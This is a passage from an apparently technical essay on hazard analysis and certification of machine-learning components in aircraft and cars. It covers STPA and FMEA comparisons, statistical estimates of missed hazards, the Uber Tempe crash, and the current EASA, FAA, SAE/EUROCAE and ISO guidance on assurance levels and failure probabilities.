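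The 19 requirements are the more persuasive result, since anyone can check whether a document contains them. But their number does not show how much they would reduce the risk. Hobbs and colleagues' analysis of the neural-network wingman produced 86 requirements, many of them repetitive. A team that knows its method is being evaluated also has a strong reason to keep looking for more requirements.

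Another weakness of Fleming, Thomas and Leveson's comparison of STPA with ARP 4761 is that it reworks the aircraft wheel brake example from the original ARP 4761. A teaching example probably leaves out much that a manufacturer would include, so the comparison cannot show what an experienced aviation team would have missed. The comparison is more convincing about the kinds of causes each process considers, because an analyst who follows the published example closely will spend most of the time on failures.

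Comparisons that do not involve STPA also tend to find that methods have different strengths. Sulaman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Stålhane and Sindre compared FMEA with misuse cases, which describe how someone could use a system wrongly. Misuse cases were better for failures involving users, and FMEA for failures inside the system.

For a collision avoidance system with a learned component, the evidence supports using two methods with different people, but not dropping the hazard table in favor of STPA. None of these comparisons measured how well either method finds the situations in which a trained network makes mistakes.

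### How many hazards did both lists miss?

Nobody has a complete list of the braking system's hazards, so nobody can say what share each analyst found. The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate, using a formula that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many of a second catch carry a mark. For two lists of hazards,

total ≈ (number in first list × number in second list) / number in both

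Counting two FMEA hazards as one when they match the same STPA hazard leaves 19 entries in the FMEA list. The estimated total is then 22 × 19 / 11 = 38 hazards. The two analysts found 30 between them, so about 8 would still be missing.

This figure is sensitive to how the hazards are matched. Treating the two doubtful pairs as matches raises the overlap to 13 and lowers the estimated total to 32, with about 4 missing. The formula also assumes that the lists are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard to find with any method, and too high if the methods tend to find different kinds of hazard.

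A third analyst, a longer set of guidewords or a more detailed control diagram could make the estimate steadier, but none of them could show that the list of hazards was complete. They all depend on someone's description of the system and its surroundings, which may omit the source of a hazard.

### Learning from service

Engineers deal with an incomplete list by continuing to add to it after the system enters service. Operators report incidents, and the safety team checks whether each one fits an existing row. A report that fits no row is the most valuable kind. The reports also give a rough measure of how much the table still lacks, by a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

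P(next incident is of a new kind) ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of incidents

If the operators of the light aircraft file 200 reports, and 12 kinds of incident appear only once, the chance that the next report describes a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. If this figure does not fall as reports accumulate, the table is far from complete. The formula does not account for severity, so even if the chance of a new kind of incident is only 1%, that incident could be a collision.

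Crash records can lead a safety team to focus on the wrong hazard. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. A team reading that record would have worried about sudden braking, the danger that the one-second delay addressed. It would have found no case of a car hitting a pedestrian, even though the fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

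Near misses and internal data are more informative. If Uber had counted how often its software changed a moving object's label and discarded the object's history, the count would probably have risen with every jaywalker. The light aircraft could record each intruder that its camera first detected at close range, and each track that ended and then reappeared. An intruder that the camera never detected would leave no record, so the manufacturer would also need pilots' reports, ground radar or data from gliders' position recorders.

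Reports help only if someone acts on them in time. When two aircraft collided at Überlingen, seventeen months after the near-collision over Japan, their crews' manuals still gave conflicting instructions on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. Law's bulletin recommended that airlines review their training so that all crews would follow TCAS advisories, but it came out after the collision.

Uber revised its software after the Tempe crash. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed, and it could brake hard to soften a collision that it could not avoid. The company also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is encouraging, but replaying the crash that the engineers were trying to fix is an easy test. The changes also affect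 other hazards in the table. If the software attaches one object's history to another, it can predict the wrong path for both. A car allowed to brake harder can also do more harm when it reacts to a false alarm.

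## What aviation and road-vehicle rules ask for

A regulator has to accept the developer's evidence before a system enters service. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has issued guidance on learned components as a Concept Paper and has begun turning it into rules with a first Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. In the United States, the FAA has published a roadmap and works out the details with each applicant individually. Both authorities also take part in a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards. The committee is writing one standard under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. Carmakers have ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

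The general safety rules for aircraft are binding whether or not a system contains a neural network. The texts written specifically for learned components have less force.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Advisory, but EASA can apply it to a particular project | Machine learning that assists a person or works with one |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Proposed guidance, comments closed | Adds more techniques and systems with no person present |
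| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed rule, comments closed | General requirements for the same systems as Issue 02 |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | Advisory | Principles for approving AI |
| FAA issue papers | Agreement with one applicant | One product or function |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Networks trained on labeled data, up to assurance level C |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Published, voluntary | Road vehicles |

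### The failure probability in EASA's guidance

In Issue 02, EASA accepts the usual practice of assigning failure rates to hardware but not to software. For a learned component, which EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, it asks for more than development assurance. The applicant still starts with a functional hazard assessment, and then under Objective SA-01 must address whatever machine learning adds to the safety assessment. If the assessment must be quantitative, the performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode.

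EASA agrees with Pai that a network's error rate belongs in the calculation, and its example procedure resembles his. Developers list the ways the component can fail and choose a metric for each. They convert the measured performance into a probability, with a margin for the difference between measured errors and those expected on new data. Then they work out how the conventional software that runs after the network changes that probability.

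Pai's sign detector shows how the numbers would run. Suppose the network misses 10% of the test images and the margin is 1.2 percentage points:

miss rate expected in service ≤ 0.100 + 0.012 = 0.112

If misses are independent, a miss rate of 0.112 per image gives the 6-in-12 vote a failure probability of about 1 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, half the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. That miss rate includes a margin of 1.2 percentage points, which doubles the calculated failure probability from 5 × 10⁻⁵.

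EASA warns that these error rates are averages, so it wants developers to look for regions of the operational design domain where errors concentrate and to add a limit or a safeguard there. Low sun would be such a region for the light aircraft's camera. In a footnote, EASA concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

The guidance also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a training set with hardly any gliders seen head-on, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or unreliable labels, and some of it remains however much data the developers collect. They should keep it as low as practicable and account for what remains in the calculation.

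EASA expects a monitor that detects inputs outside the operational design domain, along with functions that keep the aircraft safe when such inputs occur. It acknowledges that detection is much harder for images than for a short list of numbers. In one example of what can go wrong, the autoencoder in SMIRK rejected thousands of images of a construction worker. When a design relies on two independent components, EASA asks for particular care, such as checking that their errors are uncorrelated. It sets no numerical limit on the correlation, although showing that a correlation is small enough can take millions of joint encounters.

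EASA's overall standard is that a learned component should add no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. That works for a network that replaces the ACAS X table, but it is hard to apply to a camera that finds gliders, which has no traditional equivalent.

Issue 02 also leaves the choice of methods to the applicant. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) had to devise their own procedure for deriving a network's operational design domain from the whole aircraft system's operating conditions. They tried it on a simplified ACAS X and got a more detailed description of the domain than earlier ones for the same use. The procedure addresses seven of EASA's objectives, but they say it is not enough for a complete safety argument.

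### A ceiling at level C

At first, EASA will accept learned components only if they contain no items at development assurance level A or B. Level C normally applies to major failure conditions, for which 300,000 hours without a failure would be enough evidence. Catastrophic conditions, which require level A, would need 3 billion hours.

EASA gives different reasons for the ceiling. It has little experience of how its guidance works in operation, and nobody has yet found an acceptable way to comply with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. Even so, the ceiling keeps learned components mostly within the range where testing can support a claim.

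It is less clear whether a conventional monitor lets a developer avoid the ceiling. Aviation practice lets developers lower the assurance level of a part if an independent part would also have to fail before anything serious happened. A monitor developed to level A might then allow a network at level C to serve a function whose failure would be catastrophic. EASA forbids such reductions for items inside a learned component, but it lets different learned components in one system have different levels, which seems to leave some room for this approach. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, read EASA more strictly, as giving a learned component no credit for being part of a larger system. On that reading, even if a safety net made a network's output match the table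 exactly, the network would still have to meet the level of the function it serves.

### Checking the assumptions in service

Two more objectives concern the period after approval. Objective SA-02 requires the applicant to decide which data the aircraft must record. Objective SA-03 requires metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to show when a design assumption is no longer true. EASA suggests that aircraft manufacturers handle this through the process that already produces mandatory maintenance checks for hidden failures, such as checking the light aircraft's radio receiver every 100 hours.

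For the light aircraft's camera, one assumption is that 4% of encounters have low sun. If s is the actual share, the earlier miss rates of 16% in low sun and 0.375% otherwise give

overall miss rate = 0.16 × s + 0.00375 × (1 − s)

Suppose the safety assessment allows an overall miss rate of up to 1.5%. The formula gives that rate when s is 7.2%, so the manufacturer could use 7.2% as its threshold. The check does not depend on the camera detecting anything, because the recorder can log the sun's position and the direction of every aircraft that the transponder channel reports.

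The evaluation period is harder to set, because a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year would meet only about 30 conflicting intruders in a year. We would expect about one of those encounters to have low sun if the rate is 4%, and about two if it is 7.2%, so the count would not distinguish the two rates. The manufacturer would do better to record all traffic in view, conflicting or not, and accept that conflicts may be distributed a little differently from other traffic.

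### From guidance to rules

On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems must be reconciled with aviation law. According to AVweb, it sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses.

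Even if adopted, this proposal would not contain all the requirements for an aircraft manufacturer. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would build the general framework into the regulations for each aviation domain. EASA bases the whole rulemaking task on Issue 02, so the safety objectives described above are probably a good guide to the eventual rules.

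EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance in June and gave the industry until August 12 to comment. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error instead of from labeled examples. Issue 02 concentrated on networks trained offline on labeled data, so it would not have covered the neural-network wingman. Reinforcement learning makes the error rate harder to define because an input may have no correct answer to compare with the network's command.

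Proposed Issue 03 also covers what EASA calls Level 3, or advanced automation, where the person responsible is elsewhere or no one is responsible during the operation. Level 3 would include the light aircraft with no pilot. That aircraft's hazard table contains several catastrophic conditions, so the extended guidance would help it only if EASA also relaxed the ceiling on assurance levels. EASA said in Issue 02 that it would revisit the ceiling after gaining experience with the techniques.

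### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA started from applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of its 2024 roadmap, the agency wants to keep existing safety processes where they are adequate and introduce AI in small steps, beginning with functions whose failure matters little. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which do not change after training, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting in use, and at first will approve only learned systems. If an applicant needs a new way to show compliance, the FAA settles it in an issue paper for that project.

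Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, took this route with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed too much computation. Collins chose the function partly because it only gives advice, which put it at level D, the level for minor failure conditions. The company described the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process to the FAA, and provided test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several equipment standards. The network still had to meet the usual assurance requirements.

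This is the clearest case so far of a regulator accepting an argument for a learned component in aviation. The argument combines ordinary development assurance with measured performance in a described domain. The case is also about as easy as possible, because the network imitates a conventional algorithm, so Collins could presumably compute the right answer for any test input, and because a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. The agreement doesn't show that the same evidence would be enough for a component that uses camera images, which people have to label, or for one whose failure could injure someone.

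Bezzecchi and colleagues have since listed six characteristics of a trained model that the FAA wants to know: how precisely the output agrees with the expected output, how the model behaves inside and outside its domain, its expected error in use, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The expected error is essentially the generalization error that Pai puts in the fault tree. Applicants would turn these characteristics into requirements and produce evidence that the deployed system meets them.

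### The joint standard

Aircraft manufacturers want to satisfy both authorities with one set of evidence, as they do for conventional software. ARP6983 / ED-324, which is still unpublished, is meant to make that possible. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, now lists December 31, 2026.

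The draft keeps the functional hazard assessment and uses its result to decide how much evidence developers need. If the result is above level C, they cannot use the standard. Engineers set system-level requirements on performance and data quality, which serve as the threshold linking safety to performance. The learned component must meet these requirements with an acceptable amount of error.

The presentation also says that a deployed model is software, which is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, while its processors and sensors can fail at random like other hardware. This sounds like the traditional view that software has no failure probability, which seems to conflict with EASA's request for one. The two are compatible if "correct" means that the component meets its threshold. A network required to miss at most 10% of images is then correct when it misses 9%,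 but those misses still occur in flight, and someone has to account for them in the fault tree. If the published standard does not assign that task, an applicant could qualify the network as correct software and leave its misses out of the tree.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the draft will arrive too late to support its rulemaking, and the FAA thinks it concentrates too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA's objection seems more serious for hazard analysis, because a careful process can still produce a network that misses gliders, and only measuring that network's performance would reveal the problem.

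### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 to AI. It covers systematic errors, random hardware failures and "output insufficiencies", where a model's output is not good enough even though nothing has broken. This brings the functional insufficiencies of ISO 21448 into the safety analysis of the learned component itself. Analysts trace an unsafe output to possible causes in the model's data, training or design, then choose measures against them, such as new data requirements or a monitor. Unlike ISO 26262, which sets hardware targets, the specification gives no general figure for how often a network may be wrong, so carmakers still have to derive one for each function. It is voluntary and, as a publicly available specification, more provisional than a full international standard.

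### The traffic detector

Daedalean's detector, the subject of the CoDANN II assessment, would be a harder test than the cruising altitude function. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, the avionics manufacturer Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for approval to install a version called PilotEye in existing aircraft, with EASA validating it at the same time. The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported hopes of certification by early 2025, and AIN (2025) then gave the end of that year. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reported that a system warning of runway overruns might be certified first, followed by traffic detection, both within 12 months.

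AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, the latest detailed account, reports that the detector had passed two of four audits and that the third was due to begin in summer 2025. Neither authority appears to have announced an approval by early October 2026.

The developers seek approval at level C, according to AIN. That is one level above the Collins function and at EASA's ceiling. Level C is a little surprising because Cima and colleagues graded an unannounced loss with a threat present as hazardous even for a pilot's aid, and hazardous conditions normally call for level B. The developers may since have graded the product differently. The rules for small airplanes may also explain the choice, since the FAA's 2011 circular accepts level C for hazardous conditions in all but the commuter class.

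AOPA describes the detector as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems. This is fair when the intruder has a transponder, because those systems can also warn the pilot. But AOPA's article opens with a glider that has no transponder and appears on no other display. In that encounter, the camera provides the only electronic warning, and the pilot's only backup is looking outside. If regulators assign a lower severity because the detector is a backup, they are also assuming that pilots will keep looking outside as carefully as before.
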